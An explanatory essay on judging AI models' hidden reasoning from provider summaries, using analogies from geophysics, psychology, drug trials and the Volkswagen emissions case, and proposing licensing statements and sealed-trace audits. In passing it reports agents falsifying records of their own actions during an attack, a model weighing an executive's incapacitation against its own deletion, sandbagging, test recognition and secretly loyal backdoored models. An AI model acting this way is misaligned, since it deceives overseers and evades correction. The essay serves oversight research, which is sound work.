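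The August report handles this better by opening with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR explains that readers can tell from the statement whether OpenAI removed anything important that it and METR could not agree on how to describe. The statement's wording is therefore informative even to readers who cannot see the redacted material.

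OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning in the public report, while METR's private report had over 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the passages whose meaning it was unsure of. It also said that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its claims. If the wording is biased, the bias probably favors OpenAI.

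The public therefore has to rely on METR's account. METR reports its own errors and doubts in unusual detail, but readers can't inspect most of what it saw and have few other accounts to compare with its own. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks and permission for employees to share confidential information. The Institute also intends to have METR review its incident, so any blind spot in METR's methods could affect all three investigations. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets other people check at least one set of conclusions against it.

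### What summaries might have missed

An agent's main motive would probably survive in summaries. The agents in the OpenAI incident wrote about the scorer constantly, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that a summarizer keeps an influence when much of the trace is about it. Rare thoughts are less likely to survive. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six. A summarizer that kept a third of these thoughts would have left one or two.

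Invented events could then outnumber the real cases. Bansal and colleagues found an invented event in one summary in 150 for two other OpenAI models. At that rate, if each of the 1,300 transcripts had come with only 100 summaries, the archive would contain nearly 900 invented events. Few of them would be about alerting a human, but an outsider could not check any of them against the trace.

Summaries also can't support firmer negative conclusions than the traces behind them. After examining 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, METR would not say with confidence that Codex-Max never considered sandbagging. Someone who had only summaries of those runs would have less basis for that claim.

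It is unknown how much less outsiders would have learned from summaries, because none of these cases was a controlled comparison. METR had answers from employees, internal documents and special versions of the models as well as the raw traces, so its findings can't be attributed to the traces alone. The models and tasks changed from one evaluation to the next, and the incident investigations began because something had already gone wrong. A proper comparison would need a second team to answer the same questions from summaries of the same runs. OpenAI could supply most of what that comparison would need, since it has a summarizer, the 1,300 transcripts, and METR's answers to seven questions about them.

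## How other sciences draw conclusions from partial access

Medical researchers have compared what drug companies published about a trial with fuller records of the same trial. Many other fields have no fuller record to consult. Nobody can dig down to check a map of the Earth's mantle or look inside a shopper's head to see why she picked one pair of stockings. Outsiders who study AI face both difficulties. A neural network is hard to interpret even for people who have full access to it, and the provider also withholds text that it could release. Better inference can partly make up for what can't be observed directly, but it helps little when a company has chosen which records to release.

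### Features that every fitting model shares

Geophysicists want to know how density and other properties vary with depth inside the Earth, but they must measure from the surface. They know the Earth's mass, its moment of inertia (how strongly it resists a change in its spin) and the frequencies at which the whole planet vibrates after a large earthquake. Each is a single number that depends on much of the interior. George Backus and Freeman Gilbert proved in the late 1960s that if one model of the interior fits a set of such numbers, infinitely many others do too.

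Moore proved that different machines can produce the same record. Backus and Gilbert looked for features shared by all the models that fit the data, to work out what an observer can still conclude.

Suppose a block has four layers of equal thickness. One measurement shows that the four densities add up to 20, and another shows that the upper two add up to 6, so the lower two add up to 14. From top to bottom, the densities could be 2, 4, 7 and 7, or 1, 5, 4 and 10. Every model that fits has an average density of 3 in the upper half and 7 in the lower half, so a geophysicist can report those averages. But density never falls with depth in the first model, while in the second it falls from 5 to 4 between the second and third layers. The two measurements therefore can't determine whether density ever falls with depth, or what the third layer's density is.

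The general method works the same way. Let m(r) be the unknown property at depth r, and let Gᵢ(r) be how strongly that depth affects measurement i, which physics supplies. In the simplest case, each measurement is

dᵢ = ∫ Gᵢ(r) m(r) dr.

The geophysicist multiplies each measurement by a chosen weight aᵢ and adds up the results:

Σ aᵢdᵢ = ∫ A(r) m(r) dr, where A(r) = Σ aᵢGᵢ(r).

The left side contains only measurements and weights, so it is the same for every model that fits the data. The right side is an average of the unknown property over a "window" A(r). The geophysicist picks weights that make this window as narrow as possible around the depth of interest. If the narrowest possible window is 300 kilometers wide, the data can't establish whether there is a layer 50 kilometers thick. Backus and Gilbert showed how to find the shortest distance that a given set of data can resolve at each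 depth. Minkoff (1996) writes in *A computationally feasible approximate resolution matrix for seismic inverse problems* that the solutions are generally not unique at each point but may still have unique averages.

Measurement errors make this harder, a problem that Backus and Gilbert (1970) studied. If each measurement of the block has an independent error of about 1, the sum for the lower half has an error of about 1.4, because it combines both measurements. Narrowing the window usually increases the error, so a geophysicist has to accept either a blurrier answer or a less certain one.

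Seismic tomography uses earthquake waves to produce images of the Earth's interior, somewhat as a medical scanner does for the body. Infinitely many images can fit the same data, so researchers usually select one by adding a preference, for instance for smooth models. A gradual boundary in the image may then be a feature of the mantle or a result of that preference. Mag, Zaroli and Koelemeijer (2025) warn that such choices complicate the interpretation of the images, whereas Backus and Gilbert's approach allows inferences about the real Earth. Zaroli (2016) criticizes tomographers for often ignoring uncertainty or treating it minimally. They can remedy this by publishing each average with its window, the region over which it was taken, so that readers know how much detail the data support.

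An outsider with summaries can reason in the same way. In the earlier example, 2.8% of summaries mentioned a test, which could have come from a rate of 3.9% or 24% in the raw traces. If the summarizer invents a mention no more than 0.5% of the time, at least 2.3% of the traces must contain one, however many it drops. A single estimate such as "about 4%" depends on a further assumption about the summarizer, much as a tomographic image depends on a preference for smoothness.

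Outsiders are in a weaker position than geophysicists, who know from physics how each depth affects each measurement. Nobody outside the company knows how each part of a model's reasoning affects the provider's summary, so even the 0.5% would have to come from a controlled test or from the provider.

### Shoppers who explain their choices

Psychologists can't observe a decision directly either, but they can ask the person who made it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson tested how far to trust the answers.

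In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. The pairs were identical, so no difference in quality can have guided the choice. (Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident. They had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, which didn't work.)

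In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. These admissions weren't much better evidence, because for some answers nobody reported an effect, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as the pairs had probably influenced.

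People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

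As a control, the experimenters showed the description to the students who had not read it and asked what effect it would have had. Their predictions almost exactly matched the effects that the other group reported, so both groups were probably relying on common beliefs about what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behavior from such beliefs, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. Language models did better than the students in a similar test by Mayne and colleagues, which found that a model's own explanation predicted its decisions more accurately than one written by another model.

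Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The influence they introduced was often one of several causes, so a person who named a different reason may have been partly right. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experimenters also questioned people afterward, so the results don't rule out accurate reports from people trained to observe their thinking as it happens.

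They also admitted that they had been no better than their subjects at predicting what would matter. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did influence them. A researcher who reads a model's trace and feels sure which sentence determined the answer should expect to be wrong about as often.

Before Nisbett and Wilson's work, psychologists routinely asked people for their reasons and took the answers as descriptions of a mental process. Afterwards, psychologists risked distrusting those answers too much. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study found evidence that people did have some access to their reasons. Defenders of verbal reports later argued that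 they are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence. Researchers still use the design, in which the experimenter controls a cause and then checks whether people report it.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings study proves that position influenced the shoppers' choices as a group, but not that any one shopper's explanation was false, because some who picked the right-most pair would have picked the same pair in any position. Studies that plant hints in prompts have the same limitation, since some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint.

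In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. For three pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, so they had to explain a choice they hadn't made.

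Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% when it includes those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Hall (2010) later found a similar result with tastes and smells. People detected no more than a third of those swaps overall, and they missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

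Some of the explanations were certainly false because they cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Other people apparently gave their real reasons, since they described the face they had originally chosen, for instance praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Many other remarks were too general to link to either face.

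Three raters compared the explanations that followed a swap with those that didn't, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. An outsider therefore couldn't have picked out the false explanations by how specific and confident they sounded.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely invent reasons, but not how often they do so when their choices haven't been swapped. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that invention is the norm but leave it open, and they draw no conclusion about the mechanism. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a later reply to critics, presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which almost everybody cited but nobody had built on.

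AI researchers have, in effect, built on the card trick. Hao and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning and asked for an explanation afterwards, and Ou altered the models' internal representation of the request. Both designs share the trick's strength, which is that the researcher knows what happened in each case. They also share its weakness, since inserted sentences and altered activations are as unusual for a model as a swapped photograph is for a person.

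### Chimpanzees and sign language

The psychologists in these experiments could at least assume that people's words had their ordinary meaning, but the researchers who taught chimpanzees to sign in the 1970s couldn't assume this about the chimpanzees' signs. In one famous story, a chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. A single anecdote isn't enough to tell whether she invented a compound word or named the water and then the bird.

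The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and at first believed that Nim was combining signs according to rules. He changed his mind in 1979, after studying videotapes of the lessons. Nim's longer sequences were mostly repetition, and his teachers had often made the same signs just before he did. Terrace's written records listed only Nim's signs, while the tapes also showed the teachers' prompts, which explained much of what Nim signed.

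In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare this episode with recent research on whether AI systems are developing a capacity for scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They find that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They recommend that researchers studying scheming avoid these mistakes.

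The warning applies to some of the most quotable evidence about AI. In METR's evaluation of Codex-Max, the model wrote that if the executive was incapacitated, the wipe might stop. It never canceled the emergency call in ten runs, but someone who reads only that sentence may see a ruthless agent weighing a man's death against its own survival. The sentence could come from a stable goal of avoiding deletion, or from a model trained on many thrillers continuing the scenario as if it were one. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how often such sentences appear and whether they also appear when someone else's survival is at stake.

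The comparison is weaker for questions of safety. Whether Nim had grammar depended entirely on how to interpret his signs, but when OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, that was a problem whether or not "scheming" is the right word for it. An anecdote with a complete record behind it can establish that a model did something dangerous, though establishing that the model has a lasting goal of doing so takes much more. The lack of a theory also weakens the skeptics' position, because they can explain away any behavior as imitation if they haven't said in advance what would count as scheming.

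### Antidepressant trials in journals and in regulators' files

Drug companies know the results of their own trials and have a financial interest in which results doctors read. By contrast, nobody was hiding Nim's tapes from Terrace or the real cause of a shopper's choice from Nisbett and Wilson.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, could measure the effect because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own files. A company seeking drug approval must register its trials with the FDA, specify in advance how it will analyze them, and later submit the results and raw data. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

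| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive.

Omitting some trials and rewriting others both contributed to the gap. If journals had published the same 51 trials but reported each one as the FDA judged it, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Missing trials therefore account for the rise from 51% to 73%, and rewriting accounts for the rise from 73% to 94%. In the 11 rewritten trials, the drug failed on the main outcome the company had specified in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two played it down in favor of a more flattering one.

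Doctors who relied on the journals concluded that the drugs worked better than they did. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. An advantage of 0.31 is still clearly above zero, so it would be wrong to conclude from this study that the drugs don't work. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit the negative results or journals had rejected them. Similarly, when a reason is missing from a summary of a model's reasoning, outsiders can't tell what caused the omission.

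Turner and colleagues note that none of the many statistical tests for selective reporting can reliably detect it or rule it out, so analyzing the journals alone would not have solved the problem. The FDA's files made selective reporting detectable because they listed every trial before anyone knew its results.

Even an honest paper can mislead people who read only its summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including these 74, and found 15 negative trials that journals had reported as negative. The abstracts of five of them still concluded that the treatment was effective. Those abstracts resemble a Tier III record that is smoother than the Tier II record beneath it, although readers of the papers could at least find the real result in the full text.

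Reporting has since improved. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered, and a 2007 US law required companies to report the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs and 30 trials. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10. The new rules probably explain some of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

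Most trials of a drug can still go unpublished. The FDA's files on vilazodone, one of the four, contain seven trials, but journals published only the two positive ones and none of the five negative ones. More recently, the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy reported in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal had published as positive a trial that the FDA had judged negative. The public record made this check possible, but he says it took him over 200 hours of reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings.

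### The reanalysis of Study 329

Turner's comparison relied on the FDA's judgment of each trial. For Study 329, researchers went back to individual patients' records.

The drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran Study 329 in the 1990s on 275 adolescents with major depression. They took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the data and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for them.

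They followed the company's own protocol, which defined two main outcomes and several secondary ones. On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 4 points that counted as large enough to matter under the protocol. Neither drug beat placebo on any outcome the protocol had specified.

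The 2001 article reported four significant results, all on outcomes not in the protocol. The company's internal report compared the groups on 28 measures. If a drug does nothing, 28 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold still produce 1.4 significant results on average, so a few successes among many attempts are weak evidence. According to the company's report, the four measures were part of an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it.

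The patient records mattered most for assessing harms. GSK made about 77,000 pages of case forms available. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the reanalysts had the original forms for 34% of the participants and used them to reclassify some events they thought the first analysis had miscategorized, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidality. A reader of the published tables could have counted the cases of mood lability correctly and still missed the danger. Labels for reasoning text can hide things in the same way, such as when a grader labels a plan to deceive as "considers alternatives".

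The reanalysts were not neutral either. One of them, David Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and Le Noury and colleagues disclose that a law firm had paid another reanalyst for his opinion on company documents about Study 329. They dealt with this sensibly by committing to a protocol that the company had written and putting their data online so that others could check the work. GSK said that the 2001 article reflected its authors' honestly held views and denied that it was false or misleading.

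Access to the records led to a corrected conclusion, but the journal was slow to act. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal first attached a warning to the article in 2025 and still had not finished its review in April 2026. In 2012, GSK had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents.

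GSK let the reanalysts read the case forms through a remote desktop on a site that only approved users could enter. An AI provider worried about distillation could let researchers read raw traces under similar conditions, without handing over files that a rival could train on.

### Research on a platform that its owner controls

In 2020, Meta worked with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, praised the research and called the arrangement "independence by permission."

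In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months while others kept the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, which makes the algorithm seem to protect against misinformation. But Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election. Ordinary users saw less untrustworthy news during that period than before.

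The comparison was therefore valid for those months but poor evidence about how Facebook's algorithm works at other times. Random assignment couldn't prevent this problem, because the emergency changes altered what the whole comparison group saw. Bagchi and colleagues caught it using a longer record of what people viewed on Facebook. A dated list of Meta's changes, published with the results, would have made the problem obvious from the start.

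People who study hosted models run the same risk and get less warning. Kirgis and colleagues had to repeat their test to notice that ChatGPT-5's behavior had changed.

### Engines that passed the test

Regulators used to test diesel cars mainly in laboratories, where Volkswagen's cars met the American limits for nitrogen oxides. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published measurements they had made with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit.

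The road tests proved that laboratory results did not describe ordinary driving, but not why. A faulty part, a poor calibration or an unusual route might have raised the emissions, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations. In September 2015 it admitted to regulators that its software detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. Two years later, Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the engine-control code that showed how the software worked, including how it compared the car's progress over time with the profile of a standard test.

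Laboratory tests would not have exposed the cheating, however many were run, because the cars behaved well under laboratory conditions. Investigators needed measurements under ordinary conditions to find the gap and evidence from inside to explain it. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models are a close parallel, since 450 tests without the politician's name found nothing.

Each car contained a copy of the code, so a determined researcher could extract and read it, which outsiders usually cannot do with a hosted model.

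### Where the comparisons hold for AI

Language models combine features that these other subjects have separately.

| | Can outsiders repeat the observation? | Who holds the fuller record? | Can the subject detect a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's interior | Only as new earthquakes occur | Nobody | No |
| People's reasons | Yes, with new participants | Nobody | Sometimes |
| Drug trials | Rarely, at great expense | Company and regulator | Patients know they are in a trial |
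| Facebook's algorithm | No, because the platform changes | Company | The company knew about the study |
| Volkswagen's engines | Yes | Company, but each car contains the code | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes, until the provider changes it | Provider | Often |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Anyone who runs it | Often |

Experiments are much easier to repeat on models than on people. Study 329 needed three years to recruit 275 patients, while a tester can send a model thousands of prompts in a day. Someone who controls the model can also return it to an earlier point and change one thing, which no psychologist can do with a person. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 when investigating its own incidents. An outsider can't do the same with a closed model, because the saved state includes hidden reasoning. Repetition also doesn't correct for selection, since a hundred more readings of the published antidepressant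 trials would have given 94% every time.

Open-weight models offer complete records, but of a different system. This is like having full files on one drug and only the journal articles on another. Turner's 2008 study found that journals exaggerated the benefit of all 12 drugs it covered, by 11% to 69%. A correction based on one drug would have been in the right direction for the others, but its size could have been far off. The distortion in summaries of model reasoning may vary at least as much. In the wholesale simulation, the rate of invented events was nearly five times as high for the Muse models as for two of OpenAI's.

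Test recognition is a harder problem with models than it was with Volkswagen's cars. The engine software looked for a few fixed signs of a test, which were absent when the car was driven on a road. A model may react to anything in the prompt that seems artificial, and nobody has a complete list of such cues. Its training data can also include published descriptions of the scenarios researchers use to test it, a problem Terrace did not face with Nim. Real conversations are the closest equivalent to a road test, and providers hold most of them.

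The comparison with drug trials fails on access to raw data, where it would be most useful. The law requires that the FDA receive the trial plan before the results and the raw data afterwards, and much of what the FDA concludes becomes public. Outsiders have no comparable access to raw reasoning traces. METR read OpenAI's traces under an agreement that allowed the company to block some of METR's conclusions. That is closer to Meta's arrangement with the academics than to the FDA's position.

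Later reanalysis also requires someone to have kept the material. GSK could still produce the case forms for Study 329 more than fifteen years after the trial ended. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face only weeks after it happened, but OpenAI had already withdrawn the main model. METR could therefore read the transcripts but not rerun them.

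## Standards for claims about hidden reasoning

Drug trials became easier to check once companies had to state in advance what they would measure. Li and colleagues propose a comparable discipline for people who write about a model's reasoning. Authors would attach a short declaration, called a licensing statement, that identifies what they claim, what they looked at, and which steps from one to the other somebody has tested. (The term has nothing to do with law. Evidence licenses a conclusion if it is good enough to justify it.)

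A survey by Barez and colleagues found that about a quarter of papers on chain of thought treated written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable. These papers assume that the visible reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. The share was higher in fields such as medicine.

### The parts of a licensing statement

In the table, "artifact" means whatever the author read, such as a raw trace, a summary or a final answer.

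| Part | What the author reports |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | The intended use, the property claimed and its definition, the models and tasks covered, and how the author chose the cases |
| Evidence | The access tier, the artifact, the monitor or method with its version, and the baseline or control |
| Chain of links | Whether the artifact reflects the computation, whether one artifact depends on another, and whether the monitor can recover the property from what it receives |
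| Verdict | Which conclusions the evidence licenses, licenses conditionally, or does not license |

The author marks each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A link is supported if a test backed it. It is unsupported if a test did not back it, either because the link is absent or because the test was inconclusive. It is assumed if nobody has tested it, and the author should then explain how to test it.

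A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is marked as supported, and not licensed if any of those links is marked as unsupported. If at least one is only assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed.

### A tutoring assistant that defers to authority

In Li and colleagues' example, a university audits how a tutoring assistant, DeepSeek-14B, responds to misleading claims of authority. The university wants reasoning records that reflect how the assistant reached its answers, and a monitor that detects answers swayed by such claims. The evidence comes from Li and colleagues' Stanford professor experiment.

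| Link | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From computation to trace | Unsupported | Traces in the selected cases mentioned the professor 73% of the time, but tests on the network did not establish that the mentions matched what happened inside it |
| From trace to answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed |
| From trace and answer to monitor | Supported | The monitor classified all 22 cases correctly |

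The university may therefore use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested. It may treat an answer as based on the stated reasoning only if the middle link holds. It may not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

The permission to use the monitor is limited because the monitor had the answer key, which a university won't have for every question a student brings. Also, 22 correct results out of 22 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84.6%. In the full experiment, the model gave the professor's wrong answer to 112 of 398 questions. If the monitor were right 84.6% of the time on both swayed and unswayed answers, nearly a third of its flags across the 398 questions would be false.

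The verdict rule also rewards researchers for skipping difficult tests. A conclusion is "not licensed" if the researcher ran a test that was inconclusive, but "conditionally licensed" if the researcher ran no test, even though the researcher who ran the test knows more. Requiring authors to say how an assumed link could be tested helps a little. Journals could also ask why the author didn't test it. Readers should trust a conditional conclusion no more than its weakest assumption.

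The template includes a place for a link between a raw trace and its summary. But Li and colleagues tested only Tiers I and II, so none of their results can supply that link for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### A refusal explained by its summary

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to unlock her late brother's phone. The model refuses, and the summary of its reasoning includes the sentence "The user may intend to harm someone." A researcher writes that the summary shows the model refused because it judged the user dangerous.

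That claim depends on several links, and an outsider can test some of them. The researcher could send the request 50 times each as the sister, a phone repairer, and someone who wants revenge on the phone's owner. Suppose the model refuses 47, 46 and 48 times, respectively.

| Link | Mark | Basis, or the test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the refusal | Supported | The API returned ordinary text with no classifier stop reason, and the researcher used no system prompt |
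| The raw trace contains the judgment | Assumed | The provider or an auditor could compare the trace with the summary |
| The judgment in the trace reflects the computation | Assumed | Someone with access to the activations could look for it there |
| The judgment caused the refusal | Unsupported | The model refused about equally often whoever was asking |

The refusals do not show that the model regards everyone who asks this question as dangerous, because a simple rule against unlocking phones would produce the same refusals. The researcher also treats "may intend" as a judgment, when it expresses a possibility.

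If the model had instead refused the sister 5 times, the repairer 3 times and the vengeful user 48 times, the last link would have some support. The researcher would still need to test a harmless user with no right to the phone, to separate the effect of danger from that of ownership. Even then, the claim would be licensed only conditionally, because an outsider can't test the two middle links.

The researcher can fully support a different claim without the summary, namely that saying she wants revenge makes the model more likely to refuse this request. This claim is also more useful to anyone who needs to predict what the model will do.

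### How much evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains X | The saved summary, with the model, date and settings | Whether the raw trace contains X |
| The trace contains X | The raw trace. A summary can make this probable if the summarizer's invention rate for X is known | Whether X affected the answer |
| X influenced the answer | An experiment that changes X and as little else as possible, repeated until chance is an unlikely explanation | How the influence worked |
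| The model has a disposition to do X | A rate over a defined range of prompts in several wordings, with another model or version for comparison | Behavior on other kinds of prompt, or when the model doesn't recognize a test |
| The model never does X | No finite number of tests is enough. A clean record gives an upper limit on the rate | Rare cases, and conditions the tests did not include |

Proving one of these claims doesn't necessarily prove another. A researcher can prove that a hint influenced an answer without knowing whether the trace mentions it, and a trace can mention a hint that had no influence.

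Engineers can sometimes prove that a simpler component never behaves in a certain way. For example, an engineer who can read the code of a filter that deletes listed words can prove that it never lets one through. Nobody can yet prove such a claim about a broad kind of behavior in a large neural network.

A correct answer is also not enough to show that a model reasoned its way to it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes reasoning from two other ways of reaching a correct answer. Memorization is near-exact recall of text the model has seen before. Comprehension relies on learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. Reasoning is a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. A model that has seen only three school math problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth,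 while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next from a familiar pattern.

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to grade traces for faithfulness and validity instead of relying on final answers. On hosted models, outsiders would also be grading the summarizer's work. Part of the researchers' argument is that a network of fixed depth can't carry out a search of unlimited length before writing a token. But GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that this limit may still be high enough for many practical problems, so a very short trace does not prove that a model merely remembered the answer.

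### What researchers should report

In a hypothetical example, one researcher writes, "The model planned to deceive its users." Another describes the same finding this way: "In 6 of 400 runs between 3 and 5 November, the summary contained a plan to give the user a false figure." The second description specifies the artifact, the count and the dates, so a reader who knows how often summarizers invent things can judge how strong the evidence is.

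Every report should give the exact model version and the dates of the research, because a provider can change the model or the summarizer without announcing it. It should also give the display setting, because a progress note, a full summary and an empty field are different kinds of evidence, and a reader can't tell from a quotation which setting the researcher used.

Researchers should publish the complete prompts, including the system prompt and any tool descriptions, because a tool can change what the model writes and whether a summary is returned. They should give the number of samples and say how many returned no summary, an error or a classifier refusal. If they quote a striking passage, they should say how they found it, because a passage that appeared in the first ten runs is different evidence from one that a program selected from 50,000.

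A report should also list the rival explanations the researcher tested and the obvious ones the researcher did not test. In the phone example, these would include a rule against the topic, a filter that reacts to the word "locked", and an operator's hidden instruction.

If a language model graded the text, readers need to know the model's version, its accuracy against a baseline, and the kinds of mistakes it made. Li and colleagues point out that checking a grader against human labels stops working once the grader may be better than the humans. Researchers can test a claimed security flaw by running the exploit, but claims about deliberation rarely have such a test. The nearest equivalent is to plant a known cause and see whether the grader finds it.

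### Checking a summary against a sealed trace

An outside audit of a summarizer's error rates is credible only if the provider can't alter the traces or the summaries beforehand. Existing tools can do most of what such an audit requires.

The provider would first seal each trace as soon as the model finished writing it. It could do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The provider would add a secret random number to the trace before computing the hash, so that nobody could confirm a guess about a short trace. It would then send the hash to the customer with the summary. Anthropic already sends developers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which might serve the same purpose if an auditor could have it decrypted.

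The auditor would then choose at random from responses that customers had already received. The provider could no longer improve the chosen summaries, and it would not have known in advance which ones to write carefully.

Next, the provider would open the chosen traces in an environment that prevents copying. The auditor would check each trace against its hash, compare it with the summary, and publish only how often the summarizer omitted or invented each kind of content.

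Rarer errors require larger samples. If summaries invented content at the 0.35% rate found in the wholesale study, an auditor who compared 300 pairs would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one invention, and would need about 855 pairs for a 95% chance. Omissions of a rare topic are harder to measure. If 2% of traces mention a suspected test, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 examples. A program could search all the sealed traces for the topic, and the auditor could then sample from the matches, plus some non-matches in case the program missed indirect mentions.

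A hash proves that nobody has changed a trace since the provider hashed it, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could hash a cleaned-up version. Secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that can certify which program they ran, would make this harder. If the model and the summarizer both ran inside enclaves, certificates could show that a particular summarizer received the trace that a particular model produced. The auditor would still have to read both texts to check whether the summary was accurate.

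Records of an agent's actions also have to be kept where the agent can't alter them. Sealing the transcripts that agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack would only have preserved the forgeries. A separate system has to record what each command does as it runs.

### Audits that expire

The results of such a check would apply only until the provider changed the model or the summarizer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding about summaries might state the summarizer's version and expire when the provider replaces that version.

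They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the industry's current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the organization as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

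If reports like METR's stated an assurance level, readers would know from the start how much the findings depend on the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that when information is too sensitive to share, an AI system could summarize or analyze it for the auditor. But an auditor who receives only a summary of the traces has the original problem again, because a summary is Tier III evidence. The problem would be much less serious if the auditor chose the summarizer, tested it on traces with known contents, and could read a random sample of the originals.

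Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing would probably benefit those organizations. But the proposal addresses the auditors' own incentives by calling for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a separate body to oversee the auditors.

### Controlled access to raw traces

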